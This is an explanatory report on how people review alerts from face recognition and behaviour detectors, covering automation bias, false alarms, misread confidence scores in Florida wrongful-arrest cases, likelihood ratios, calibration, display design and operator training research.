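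The system got every pair right, so participants could have scored 100% by copying its answers, but nobody reached that score. They improved with its help but often overruled it, and they remained less accurate on mismatches than on matches. They were also biased towards answering "match" from early in the test, more strongly when the screen showed only the system's decision than when it also showed a similarity score.

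Unlike Carragher and colleagues, Mueller's team found no link between people's trust in AI and their gains from the system. The participants who were already good at matching faces made the best use of it. People may have overruled the system so often partly because they and the software differ in which faces they rate as alike. Human and machine similarity ratings correlated at only about 0.5 for true pairs, so the system must often have labelled two pictures a match when they didn't look like one to the participant.

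Errors are much rarer in London than in these experiments. About one alert in 170 this year is known to have been false. If the low-prevalence effect gets stronger as errors get rarer, an officer who compares the two images will tend to accept nearly any match. No published experiment has tested people at that rate, and doing so would take thousands of pairs per participant. But unlike the volunteers, officers can speak to the person and check a document before they act on the match.

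### When most alerts are false

The opposite problem arises with detectors that raise many false alarms. Guards learn that most alerts are false, so they respond slowly or stop responding, and they miss the few alerts that matter. Suppose one alert in ten is real, and a guard can't tell from the screen which ones are real and follows up only one in ten. Of every hundred alerts, ten will be real, and the guard will respond to about one of those and miss the other nine.

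Carragher and colleagues cite earlier research on why this happens. People lose trust in an automated aid when it makes errors that look obvious to them, and then doubt its other decisions. This is a particular risk with behaviour detectors, because a person can see immediately when one has mistaken a puddle for a suitcase. A false face match at a strict threshold is less obvious, so it probably damages trust less.

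Missed events affect guards differently from false alarms. Guards who learn that a detector overlooks fights have a reason to keep watching the cameras while it is silent, whereas a detector that mostly raises false alarms gives them a reason to ignore its alerts. Two detectors with the same overall accuracy can therefore lead guards to form quite different habits.

The French trial suggests but doesn't prove that false alarms lead staff to ignore alerts. Staff in Cannes left many alarms unprocessed, but so few people were on duty that they may have run out of time. An experiment would have to hold the workload constant and vary the share of alerts that are real. False alarms can't explain every ignored alert, since people in the Mueller experiment overruled a system that had made no errors.

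### The "presumption to intervene"

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched officers make these decisions in public at six of the Metropolitan Police's trial deployments. Their 2019 *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* describes a "presumption to intervene", in which officers tended to treat an alert as a reason to stop someone, although their task was first to decide whether the match was credible.

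The system produced 42 matches that the researchers could analyse. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible and decided to act on the other 26. Four of the people matched disappeared into the crowd, and officers stopped the remaining 22. Identity checks showed that the system had identified eight of them correctly and 14 incorrectly.

Officers rejected more than a third of the system's matches, so they were not simply deferring to it. But even if all 16 rejected matches were false, they caught only 16 of the 30 known errors. Edakoth's untrained volunteers caught about 79% of the hardest false matches, though they had good photographs and no time pressure. The way the work was organised may also have made the officers' task harder. Once an alert has reached a team on the street and the person is walking away, officers can stop them quickly, but may lose them if they take time to compare the images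 carefully.

The 2019 figures don't describe the current system, whose alerts are almost always correct. The presumption therefore does less harm in total, but it may be stronger, because each correct alert gives officers another reason to trust the next.

### How a lookalike contaminates a line-up

After a retrospective search, the investigator often looks for a second source of evidence. What the police already know about the candidate and a witness's identification of the candidate both seem independent, but may not be.

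In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare a picture of a criminal with three candidates whom face recognition had supposedly returned. Each candidate came with a randomly assigned biographical detail. Participants thought the candidate with the detail that suggested guilt looked most like the criminal, and misidentified that candidate most often. Knowing that a candidate has a record for burglary may make a reviewer see a stronger resemblance to the burglar. The investigator may then count the record and the resemblance as separate evidence, although the record influenced how strong the resemblance seemed.

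Line-ups have a related problem. Suppose a shop assistant sees a thief, and a search on the CCTV picture returns an innocent man who looks like him. The police put the man's photograph in a line-up with photographs of five others, chosen because they fit the assistant's general description. The assistant looks for the face closest to the one she remembers, and the software has selected this man from millions of people for his resemblance to that face.

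A witness's pick is weaker evidence when the suspect looks more like the thief than the others in the line-up do. Suppose, using invented figures, that witnesses pick the thief 60% of the time when he is in the line-up, and pick somebody 40% of the time when he isn't. If an innocent suspect looks no more like the thief than the other five do, he gets a sixth of the mistaken picks, so about 7% of witnesses choose him. Witnesses are then nine times as likely to pick the suspect if he is guilty. If an innocent suspect is the obvious lookalike and gets half of the mistaken picks, 20% of witnesses choose him, and they are only three times as likely to pick the suspect if he is guilty. The witness may be equally confident in both cases.

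Filling the other five places in the line-up with more lookalikes from the same search may not solve the problem. People and software judge similarity differently, so five faces that score as highly as the suspect's may still look less like the thief to a witness. Mueller and colleagues warn that line-ups with software-selected faces can be unfair for this reason.

After studying the man's photograph, the assistant may also remember his face instead of the thief's, and later recognise him in court because she saw him in the line-up. If the "witness" never saw the theft and works only from the CCTV picture, the line-up just repeats the comparison that the software and the reviewer have already made.

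### Combining human and machine judgements

In all the experiments with labels, a person saw the system's answer before making the final decision. An alternative is to collect both judgements separately and average them. Suppose the system scores a pair of strangers at 4.2 on a five-point scale of similarity and a true pair at 4.4, while a reviewer rates them 1.5 and 3.5. The system's scores are 0.2 apart, but the averages, 2.85 and 3.95, are 1.1 apart. Averaging helps when different pairs are difficult for the person and the system.

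Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, examined when combining a person's judgement with an algorithm's works. They took existing ratings of 84 pairs of faces by 73 people, including 27 forensic examiners and 32 students, and averaged each person's ratings with the scores of an algorithm published in 2015. They measured accuracy as the chance that a pair showing the same person gets a higher rating than a pair showing two different people, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The algorithm alone scored 0.947.

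Averaging a person's judgements with the algorithm's helped most when the two were about equally accurate, and the benefit shrank steadily as the gap grew. Including a less accurate person's judgements could still improve on the algorithm alone, as long as that person scored at least 0.855, which was 0.092 below the algorithm's score.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.947 | 0.947 |
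| Algorithm averaged with every person | 0.962 | 0.874 |
| Algorithm averaged only with people inside the limit, and used alone otherwise | 0.969 | 0.947 |

When the researchers paired the algorithm with each participant, 18 of the 73 pairings did worse than the algorithm alone. The best set of human pairs, working without the algorithm, did about as well as the selective human-machine method on this test, but less well on a second one.

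Signal detection theory explains why there is a limit. If two judges make independent errors of the same spread, the sensitivity of their average is:

$d'_{average} = \frac{d'_1 + d'_2}{\sqrt{2}}$

Averaging two judges' ratings beats the better judge alone only if the weaker judge has at least 41% of the better one's sensitivity. In the second test, which had 184 participants and an algorithm that scored 0.958, this rule predicts that people help if they score above about 0.76, and the researchers found a threshold of 0.77. In the first test, the predicted threshold was 0.75 but the actual one was 0.855. People and the algorithm may have made more of the same mistakes there, which would leave less for averaging to correct.

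The limit therefore depends on the test and the algorithm, so an organisation can't just reuse the paper's 0.092. The researchers also chose the limit and measured its benefit on the same data, which probably makes the selective method look slightly better than it is. People can add little to a nearly perfect algorithm. None of Mueller's participants could have improved on a system that got all 160 pairs right, though they might have with worse pictures.

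The larger obstacle is that police reviewers rarely make an independent judgement. An officer who receives an alert already knows that the system has found a match, and never sees the pairs it rejected. To benefit from averaging, a force would have to collect the reviewer's rating before revealing the system's answer, and mix in enough pairs below the threshold that the reviewer couldn't guess the answer. This is feasible for a passport office or a retrospective search, where a few minutes' delay does little harm, but much less so for an officer beside a camera van, who has to decide before the person walks away.

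## What does a confidence score mean, and does showing it help?

Operators often receive a confidence score with a match, and many systems display it as a percentage. In two recent Florida cases, police and prosecutors used such a percentage as evidence against men who lived hundreds of miles from the crime.

### A 93% match and an 85% match

On the night of 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed in federal court for Robert Dillon, alleges that an officer then photographed the restaurant's CCTV screen with his phone, and that a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face recognition search, apparently with those photographs. According to the complaint, the investigator, Scott O'Connell, wrote in his notes that the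 pictures "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

O'Connell repeated the phrase when he applied for an arrest warrant, and a judge signed it. Dillon, a crab fisherman, lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers and says he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. A deputy arrested him at home in August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charge that October, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Pinellas sheriff among defendants in lawsuit over wrongful AI identification*.

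The ACLU alleges that the sergeant didn't tell O'Connell how many candidates the search had returned or how the others had scored, and sees no sign that O'Connell asked. It is also unclear which software produced the 93%. Dillon's original complaint attributed the search to FACES, a database run by the Pinellas County sheriff, but the amended complaint drops that sheriff as a defendant and doesn't name the database. Without the software's name and version, nobody can look up how often two strangers score 93.

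In response to the original suit, the Pinellas sheriff's office said that face recognition results are "never 'matches'" and that officers must investigate independently, according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*.

The other case began in April 2025, when a Jacksonville man bought a car from someone he met in a supermarket car park and then learned it was stolen. Investigators searched with surveillance footage, and the software returned Jalil Richardson, of Charlotte, North Carolina, as an 85% match. Richardson spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the case, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. His time cards showed he was at work, 400 miles away, when the thief sold the car.

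Prosecutors told Action News Jax, a local television station, that the 85% match and two eyewitness identifications were enough for probable cause, the standard US police must meet to arrest someone. The witnesses were the buyer and his brother, who had each spent about half an hour with the seller. The sheriff's office denied that face recognition was the deciding factor.

It also described the similarity score as "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are". This confuses a measurement of how similar two patterns are with a probability, which is the chance that a statement such as "these two pictures show the same man" is true. When the station asked what percentage investigators consider sufficient to pursue a lead, the office said it was working on an answer.

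### Why a similarity score isn't a probability

Face recognition software typically turns each face into a list of several hundred numbers. A list like this can be treated as a direction in space, and many systems compare two faces by taking the cosine of the angle between their directions. The cosine is 1 if both lists point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The supplier then decides how to display it. Here are two invented but reasonable scales:

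| Cosine | Scale A: 50 × (1 + cosine) | Scale B: 100 × cosine, with negatives shown as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 93% | 86% |
| 0.70 | 85% | 70% |
| 0.40 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.00 | 50% | 0% |

On scale A, two faces with nothing in common score 50%. Both scales put every pair of faces in the same order. If the user also converts the threshold, a system makes the same decisions with either scale, so measuring its accuracy can't establish which one is "right". But an investigator would probably react differently to 85% and 70%, even though both describe the same comparison.

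Real scales vary at least as much. The ACLU notes that some run from zero to 1,000. A supplier can also change the scale in a software update, so a reviewer who has learned from experience that results scoring above 90 are usually correct may have to relearn what the scores mean.

A second common mistake, which people with some statistical training also make, is to treat the share of strangers who reach a score as the chance that a match at that score is wrong. Suppose a tester finds that only one pair of strangers in a million scores 93 or more. This doesn't make a match at 93 99.9999% certain, because in a gallery of ten million, about ten strangers would score that high.

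### Turning a score into a probability

Converting a confidence score into the probability that a match is correct requires knowing how strongly the score separates same-person pairs from different-person pairs, and how likely the match was before anyone ran the search.

The likelihood ratio measures the separation. It compares how often the score s occurs among pairs that show the same person with how often it occurs among pairs that show different people:

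$LR(s) = \frac{P(s \mid same)}{P(s \mid different)}$

Suppose a laboratory runs the software on 100,000 same-person pairs and 100 million different-person pairs, using pictures like those in the case. The software gives scores between 92 and 94 to 2,000 of the same-person pairs (2%) and 200 of the different-person pairs (0.0002%). The likelihood ratio for a score in that range is 2 divided by 0.0002, or 10,000.

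The prior odds are the odds that the candidate is the right person on everything except the face. Multiplying gives the odds afterwards:

$posterior\ odds = LR \times prior\ odds$

Odds of a to b are the same as a probability of a/(a + b). With a likelihood ratio of 10,000:

| Before the search, the candidate was | Prior odds | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 11 people with a key to the room | 1 to 10 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
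| One of about 1,000 guests in a hotel | 1 to 1,000 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| One of about 10,000 people at a match | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One of about a million people in a region | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 100 | 1% |

The score, the software and the pictures are the same in every row. The calculation uses the same base-rate formula as for alerts, but applies it to one particular score. The ratio of 9,000 in the earlier street example was an average over all alerts, so an alert that barely passes the threshold is weaker evidence than that average, and one far above the threshold is stronger.

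When investigators have no other lead, a search of a statewide database belongs near the bottom of the table, or below it. FACES alone held over 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the ACLU. Dillon's prior odds of being the man sought were lower than an average Floridian's, because the restaurant's manager had described that man as a regular customer and Dillon lived 300 miles away. The investigator had both facts before he applied for the warrant.

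The other candidates' scores also count. Take a gallery of one million people, with an even chance that the man in the CCTV picture is among them. Each person in the gallery then starts with a probability of one in two million. If the top candidate's score has a likelihood ratio of one million, his weight is one million divided by two million, or 0.5. The possibility that the man isn't in the gallery at all keeps its weight of 0.5. To get the candidate's probability, divide his weight by the sum of all the weights:

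| Other candidates | Calculation | Probability for the top candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None score high enough to matter | 0.5 / 1.0 | 50% |
| One with a likelihood ratio of 800,000 | 0.5 / 1.4 | 36% |
| Nine with the same score as the top candidate | 0.5 / 5.5 | 9% |

An investigator who hears only "93%" can't tell these cases apart, so it matters whether the sergeant passed on the rest of the list.

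Further evidence works the same way, provided it is independent of the face. A reviewer's agreement that a high-scoring pair matches is weak evidence. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, volunteers accepted 67% of true pairs and 21% of the hardest false ones. That is a likelihood ratio of about 3, so a volunteer's acceptance would raise a 1% probability of a match to about 3%.

Time cards can be much stronger evidence. Suppose a guilty man could produce cards like Richardson's one time in 1,000, while an innocent man with his job nearly always could. The likelihood ratio is then about 1,000 to 1 in favour of innocence, enough to lower the probability of guilt from 91% to about 1%. An investigator who has a high score and no other evidence should therefore look for facts that would rule the candidate out, which often take little effort to check.

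### Calibration

Some systems present their scores as probabilities. Behaviour and object detectors often do, because their classifiers output numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 across the possible classes. Those numbers look like probabilities whether or not they match how often the classifier is right.

A system is calibrated if they do match: of the alerts it marks 80%, 80% prove correct. To check this, a tester sorts alerts into bands by stated confidence and counts how many in each band were correct. Here is an invented example with 1,000 alerts:

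| Average stated confidence | Alerts | Correct | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 340 | 85% | 10 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 200 | 110 | 55% | 5 points |
| 30% | 100 | 40 | 40% | 10 points |

Expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of alerts in each band:

$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n} \, |accuracy_b - confidence_b|$

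In this case it is 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 10, or 9 points. The system is overconfident in the top three bands and underconfident in the bottom one.

A useful display has to give correct alerts higher numbers than false ones, as well as having a low calibration error. In the example, 700 of the 1,000 alerts were correct, so a system that marked every alert 70% would have a calibration error of zero but wouldn't help the guard choose between them.

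Poor calibration is common in the kind of neural network that detectors use, and developers can often reduce it. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that one network for classifying small photographs had a calibration error of about 16.5 points. They reduced the error to about 1.3 points by dividing the network's raw outputs by a single number before converting them to percentages. They chose that number using photographs the network hadn't been trained on. The correction changes the stated confidence but not the predicted class.

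Calibration holds only for conditions like those in the test. Suppose a supplier has calibrated a face recognition system so that 95% of the alerts marked 95% are correct, which is odds of 19 to 1. If the police then use it elsewhere, the screen will still show 95%, even though the share of correct alerts may no longer be 95%.

| What has changed | Actual odds | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
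| Nothing | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| Listed people are a tenth as common in the crowd | 1.9 to 1 | 66% |
| The gallery is ten times as large, and nobody added to it ever passes the camera | 1.9 to 1 | 66% |
| The passers-by belong to a group with 23 times the false match rate | 0.83 to 1 | 45% |
| Faces are tiny, so the score's likelihood ratio is 250 instead of 10,000 | 0.48 to 1 | 32% |

The factor of 23, described earlier, is the average ratio between West Africans and Eastern Europeans for ten leading algorithms. The last row assumes that the score becomes a quarter as common among same-person pairs and ten times as common among strangers.

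If the crowd or the gallery changes, the police can correct the figure by arithmetic, as long as they can estimate the new base rate. A new camera changes the likelihood ratio itself, and only a new test with pictures from that camera can measure the new ratio. A supplier could therefore more honestly provide a likelihood ratio, describe the pictures used to measure it, and leave the prior odds to the investigator. Many forensic laboratories report other kinds of evidence this way. But investigators would then have to multiply that ratio by the prior odds, and few have learned how.

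### Alarms with more than one level

Even a rough indication of confidence can help a guard who has too many alerts to check. Suppose a detector raises 100 alerts in a shift, 30 of them real, and the guard has time to check 25. A guard who chooses at random finds seven or eight real events on average. If the detector instead marks 25 alerts red, of which 20 are real, and 75 amber, of which ten are real, a guard who checks the red ones finds 20. The detector is no better than before, but the colours give the guard information that the software already had and a plain alarm leaves out.

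Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested this idea in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*. Participants followed a moving target on a screen while judging whether four displayed numbers came from a "signal" or a "no signal" condition. A simulated monitoring system alerted them and indicated how likely a signal was, either by colour or in synthetic speech. These alarms could improve performance on both tasks and helped participants divide their attention, without necessarily adding to their workload.

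Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared likelihood alarms with ordinary ones in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, again with two tasks at once. Participants trusted the likelihood alarms more, followed them more often and did better on both tasks. Some participants could also check an alert against the underlying data. This option improved how people handled alerts with both kinds of alarm, but it hurt performance on the other task only with the ordinary alarm, presumably because people spent time on alerts that weren't worth checking.

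Both results are encouraging for control rooms, where a guard watches many cameras and can look at the footage before sending anyone. They are less informative about an officer beside a camera van, who receives a few alerts in a shift and has time to look at each one.

Colour coding also has a drawback that average performance may not show. In the example above, a guard who learns to ignore amber will miss the ten real events among the amber alerts. That may be acceptable if the events are unattended buckets, but it isn't if they are people on railway tracks, so an organisation has to decide what staff do with amber alerts before it introduces them.

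### Confidence that changes from case to case

McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots a more detailed display in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. Ice can form on an aircraft's wings or its tail, and the right response to wing icing can be dangerous if the ice is on the tail, and vice versa. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator, with an aid that identified the problem and recommended a response. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

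Pilots with the updated display had fewer ice-related stalls. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. A figure for overall reliability couldn't have helped in this way, because it gives no reason to follow the aid on one approach and doubt it on the next. Unlike police reviewers, the pilots could also quickly tell from how the aircraft behaved whether they had chosen correctly.

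Showing a model's confidence can help people judge when to trust it without necessarily improving their decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked online participants to predict whether people earned more than a certain amount, based on details such as age and occupation. An AI model of about the same ability gave its own prediction. Participants who saw the model's confidence followed it more when it was confident and less when it wasn't, but their final predictions were no more accurate.

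This is probably because people and the model found the same cases hard. Suppose the model is unsure about 20 cases in 100 and gets 60% of them right. If a person also gets 60% of those cases right, accuracy is the same whoever decides. Confidence scores improve decisions only if the operator has other information to use when the system is unsure, such as knowledge of the site, a second camera or a document to check. An officer who can ask for a name can get that information, but a reviewer who has only the same two photographs may have nothing to add.

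The researchers also tested explanations that showed participants how each detail had affected the model's prediction. According to the summary in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), these explanations had no significant effect on trust or behaviour.

All this assumes that the displayed confidence is roughly right. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave participants advice from an AI system with calibrated, overconfident or underconfident scores. Poorly calibrated scores made participants rely on the system at the wrong times and benefit less from its advice, and most had trouble noticing the poor calibration.

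In a second experiment, the researchers told participants how well calibrated the system was. This helped them detect poor calibration, but they distrusted the badly calibrated system so much that they rejected a lot of good advice, and their decisions were no better overall. A warning that "scores may be unreliable" is therefore a poor substitute for correct scores, because it lowers trust in every score equally and the operator still doesn't know which ones to ignore.

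### A study of clinicians, and a puzzle in its results

Rezaeian and colleagues tested confidence scores on 28 clinicians in the United States, about 60% of them radiologists, who classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. Everyone went through the same five stages, with ten images in each. The clinicians first worked alone, then saw the AI system's diagnosis, then also saw the probability it gave to each class. In the last two stages, the system also marked the tumour's estimated location. The system's overall accuracy was 81%.

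The researchers counted a top probability of 90% or more as high confidence and anything less as low. They compared both with the stage in which clinicians saw a diagnosis but no probability. The p-value in brackets is the chance of a difference at least that large if confidence had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Measure | Low confidence shown | High confidence shown |
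|---|---|---|
| Trust (five-point scale) | −0.16 (0.023) | +0.10 (0.169) |
| Agreement (five-point scale) | −0.19 (0.005) | +0.11 (0.121) |
| Correct diagnoses | −8.7 points (0.675) | −1.5 points (0.020) |
| Time taken | Longer (0.009) | No clear change (0.818) |

When the confidence score was low, clinicians trusted the system less, agreed with it less and took longer. This was sensible, and similar to how the pilots behaved.

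According to the abstract, high confidence substantially increased trust and led to over-reliance, which reduced accuracy. But the increase in trust was small and could easily be due to chance.

The fall in accuracy is stranger. The 1.5-point drop for high confidence is reported as statistically significant, while the 8.7-point drop for low confidence is far from significant. The p-values imply a standard error (the margin of uncertainty) of about 0.6 points for high confidence and 21 for low, but the two standard errors are nearly equal for each of the other three measures. If the p-values for accuracy were swapped in printing, the standard errors would be 3.6 and 3.7 points, which fits the rest of the table very well.

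So the two values are probably swapped. If so, accuracy fell when the system had low confidence, and high confidence had no clear effect on it. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and someone with the data should check it. Until then, the study is only weak evidence that high scores make clinicians careless.

A more basic limit is that the study did not assign high or low confidence at random. The system was presumably less confident about the harder images, on which clinicians would have made more mistakes anyway. The stage without probabilities also always came before the stages with them, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the differences.

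### Scores beside faces

Stewart and Kukucka did assign scores at random. The previous section described the half of their experiment in which participants read biographical details about three candidates. In the other half, each candidate came with a similarity score that face recognition had supposedly produced. Participants rated the candidate with the high score as looking most like the criminal, although none of the three was the criminal.

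Like a criminal record, a confidence score can therefore change how alike two faces seem, and the investigator may again count one piece of evidence twice.

Showing the score may still be better than showing only the system's decision. Participants in Mueller and colleagues' experiment were less biased towards "match" when they saw the score as well as the decision. The score lets people distinguish a comparison just over the threshold from one far above it, which they can't do from the word "match" alone. But the system in the experiment never erred, so the results can't show whether scores help people catch errors.

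Barragan and colleagues tested a third kind of number, the system's overall accuracy. Telling volunteers that the algorithm was 65% or 95% accurate counteracted the extra influence that its labels have when faces are masked. The reminder that the algorithm makes errors seems to have made people look harder. But people can't tell from an overall rate which answers to doubt, and Carragher and Hancock's participants often overruled correct answers even when they knew the rate.

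None of these face experiments showed people a calibrated probability at the error rates found in police work. The case for showing one rests on the studies of alarms and pilots, in which people had other information to check. The benefit may well carry over to faces, but researchers would have to test that with real errors and calibrated scores.

### What should the screen show?

Designers have several options. For a single comparison they might look like this:

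| Design | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Raw score | "Similarity: 93" |
| Verbal band | "Strong resemblance" |
| Observed error rate | "12 of the last 60 alerts at about this score were false" |
| No score | The two faces |
| Judging first | The two faces, then one of the displays above after the reviewer has answered |

**Raw score.** A raw score keeps all the information. A trained reviewer can see whether the top candidate is well ahead of the others or only slightly ahead, and an auditor can later reconstruct what happened. Its great weakness is that almost everyone reads a percentage as a probability. Extreme values are the most misleading. A casino's system in Reno, Nevada, for example, gave a 100% match for the wrong man. Removing the percent sign is easy and would probably prevent some of these misreadings. Adding the false match rate at that score would give the number a meaning,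 though a reader may still mistake that rate for a probability of guilt.

**Verbal bands** are quick to read, and the experiments on likelihood alarms support using a small number of levels. But people vary widely in how they interpret a word like "likely", and two nearly identical scores can get different labels if they fall on either side of a band's edge.

It also matters whether the word describes the evidence or the conclusion. Under the 2015 guideline of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, a likelihood ratio between 10,000 and a million counts as "very strong support", which is a fair description of the evidence. But in a search across a region of a million people, a candidate with a ratio of just over 10,000 has only about a 1% probability of being the right person.

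A low rating doesn't protect anyone if staff can disregard it. In 2015, according to the ACLU, Jacksonville's software gave a low confidence level for Willie Allen Lynch, but an analyst still sent his photograph and criminal history to officers as the likely perpetrator. Lynch maintained that the match was false. If a low rating is meant to have consequences, the software or the procedure has to enforce them, for instance by requiring a second reviewer before staff share a low-rated candidate outside the unit.

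The **observed error rate** comes closest to what an operator wants to know, since it already reflects the local base rate, camera and gallery. It's also easy to understand, because it is a count of things that happened. But it is hard to collect enough cases for a precise estimate. With 12 false alerts in 60, the long-run rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 32%. If ten alerts at some score have all been correct, up to a quarter of future ones could still be false.

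Very accurate systems make this harder. The Metropolitan Police had 17 known false alerts in more than nine months. Dividing them among five score bands would leave three or four in each, too few to tell most of the bands apart. A force could show one rate for all its alerts, or pool results with other forces that use the same software and similar cameras. Pooling brings back the problem of different base rates, so each force would have to adjust the shared figure for its own base rate.

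**No score.** Hiding the number stops it from influencing how the reviewer sees the faces, which is the main lesson of Stewart and Kukucka's experiment. But reviewers can still infer from an alert that the score passed the threshold, and from the order of a candidate list which face scored highest. Hiding the ranking too would require shuffling the candidates. Reviewers would also lose useful information. On clear pictures the best software is more accurate than most people, and reviewers who can't see the score may overrule it more often.

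**Judging first.** If reviewers record an answer before they see the system's, the organisation can combine two separate judgements, with the gains described in the previous section. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested a similar approach outside face matching, with 199 people who were given AI advice on choosing healthier meals. Some had to make their own decision first, wait for the advice or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with just showing the advice and an explanation, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

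Operators who judge first can still wrongly overrule the system. Mueller's participants judged first and often overruled a perfect system, perhaps partly because people tend to defend an answer they have committed to.

A reasonable design for retrospective searches combines several of these measures. The reviewer compares the faces in random order with no scores, records a rating for each, and only then sees the scores and the false match rate at each score. If the reviewer changes a rating, the software keeps both versions so that a supervisor or court can see what the score changed. No experiment has tested this exact combination on police reviewers, but each step addresses an error that researchers have observed.

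In a control room, two or three alarm levels make more sense, because the guard's main problem is deciding where to look. An officer on the street has only a few seconds before the person walks away, so the most useful display is probably the two pictures, the date of the gallery photograph and a local error rate such as "about 1 in 30 alerts is false".

An investigator who receives a result from another unit needs details of the search and the candidates it returned. In Dillon's case, the warrant application gave the result only as a single percentage, 93%. A usable report would have given the number of candidates and how close their scores were. It would also have described the search picture, which according to the ACLU was a photograph of a screen with the face turned and partly in shadow, and stated whether anyone had tested the software on pictures that poor. A report with these details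 could have left out the percentage.

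## Does training on a system's errors improve how operators rely on it?

Courses for operators often combine the skills of comparing faces, understanding error rates, and deciding when to accept the system's output. A person can have one of these skills without the others. For example, participants in Mueller and colleagues' experiment knew that the system was over 99.9% accurate but still often overruled its correct answers. An operator who has learned facial anatomy may be no better at judging alerts, so each skill needs its own test.

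### Comparing faces

Most professional training concentrates on the face. In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) reviewed eleven courses for police, passport and border staff. All eleven teach facial anatomy and feature-by-feature comparison, but only two mention error rates.

The researchers then tested four of the courses. Everyone judged pairs of faces before and after training, and a control group took a course that the researchers didn't expect to help. People can improve just by taking a test twice, so the researchers checked whether the trainees improved more than the control group.

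| Course | Trainees | Control group | Extra gain among trainees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, one hour each | 60 psychology students | 30 students on a workplace safety course | None on any of three tests |
| Half a day, face to face | 204 staff at an Australian agency | 42 online workers on a conflict resolution course | None on any of three tests |
| Three days, face to face | 32 staff of a UK police service | 20 people on short courses already found not to work | Small, on clear photographs only |

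Towler and colleagues report effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of otherwise unexplained variation in scores that an effect accounts for, on a scale from 0 to 1. The value was at most 0.02 for the online courses and 0.01 for the half-day course. The online courses' results were 33 to 111 times as probable if the training did nothing as if it worked. The half-day course's results were 5 to 14 times as probable if the training did nothing.

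The half-day trainees had spent an average of seven years comparing faces for their agency, and about half had taken a course before. Excluding those who had taken one did not change the result. Even so, 93% of the trainees believed the course had made them more accurate, as did 31% of the control group, who had been taught about conflict resolution instead. An organisation therefore can't rely on trainees' opinions to judge whether a course worked.

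The three-day course had a larger effect on scores in the Glasgow Face Matching Test, which uses studio photographs taken on the same day, than in a test built from police casework. The effect size on the Glasgow test was 0.09, and trainees scored 93% after the course. The effect size was only 0.02 on the casework test, which is closer to these staff's daily work and paired mugshots and similar portraits with CCTV frames or pixelated pictures. Trainees scored 72% on that test after the course, and the control group scored 71%.

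Trainees on the three-day course also improved on a test that mixed upright and upside-down faces, although the researchers hadn't planned to look for that gain. The published statistics correspond to p-values of about 0.035 for the Glasgow test and 0.048 for this one. With five comparisons for the course, neither result would remain significant after the usual correction for multiple testing. The gain may be real, but another group of trainees would need to show the same improvement.

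Some courses teach people to sort features into categories, such as round, square or diamond-shaped faces, and to check whether the categories match. Researchers have found that sorting face shapes doesn't help. The three-day course emphasised a different method, rating how similar each feature is in the two pictures, which had improved novices' accuracy in an earlier experiment. But after the course, trainees' ratings of individual features were no better than the control group's at distinguishing the same person from a stranger (effect size 0.00).

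Facial examiners, who make slow and detailed comparisons for criminal investigations, outperform novices. They get more rigorous training than the three-day course, followed by long mentoring from senior colleagues who tell them when they are wrong. Reviewers at borders and passport offices seldom get such feedback, and several studies found that they don't improve with years in the job.

Examiners' skill may come partly from natural talent as well as their apprenticeship, since people who are good with faces tend to apply for the work. Towler and colleagues reply that talent and motivation don't explain why examiners also work differently. Examiners' accuracy falls less when faces are upside down, for instance, which suggests that they rely more on separate features. Distinguishing the effects of talent and training would require testing examiners before their apprenticeship and following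 them through it.

Independent research supports some parts of an apprenticeship. In an experiment by Dowsett and Burton, people who were poor at matching faces became better at doing it alone after working in pairs with people who were good at it. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study in which security professionals failed to detect rare fake IDs, recommends practice with feedback on both false documents and false identities. It also recommends varied photographs, so that trainees see how much one person's appearance can change and how alike two strangers can look.

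### Understanding error rates

People find false alarm problems much easier when the numbers are given as counts rather than probabilities. Suppose a gun detector examines 100,000 video clips a month. A gun appears in 0.004% of the clips, and the detector flags 75% of those clips and 0.06% of the rest. What share of its alerts are correct?

The detector flags three of the four clips that show a gun and 60 that don't, so three of its 63 alerts, or about 5%, are correct.

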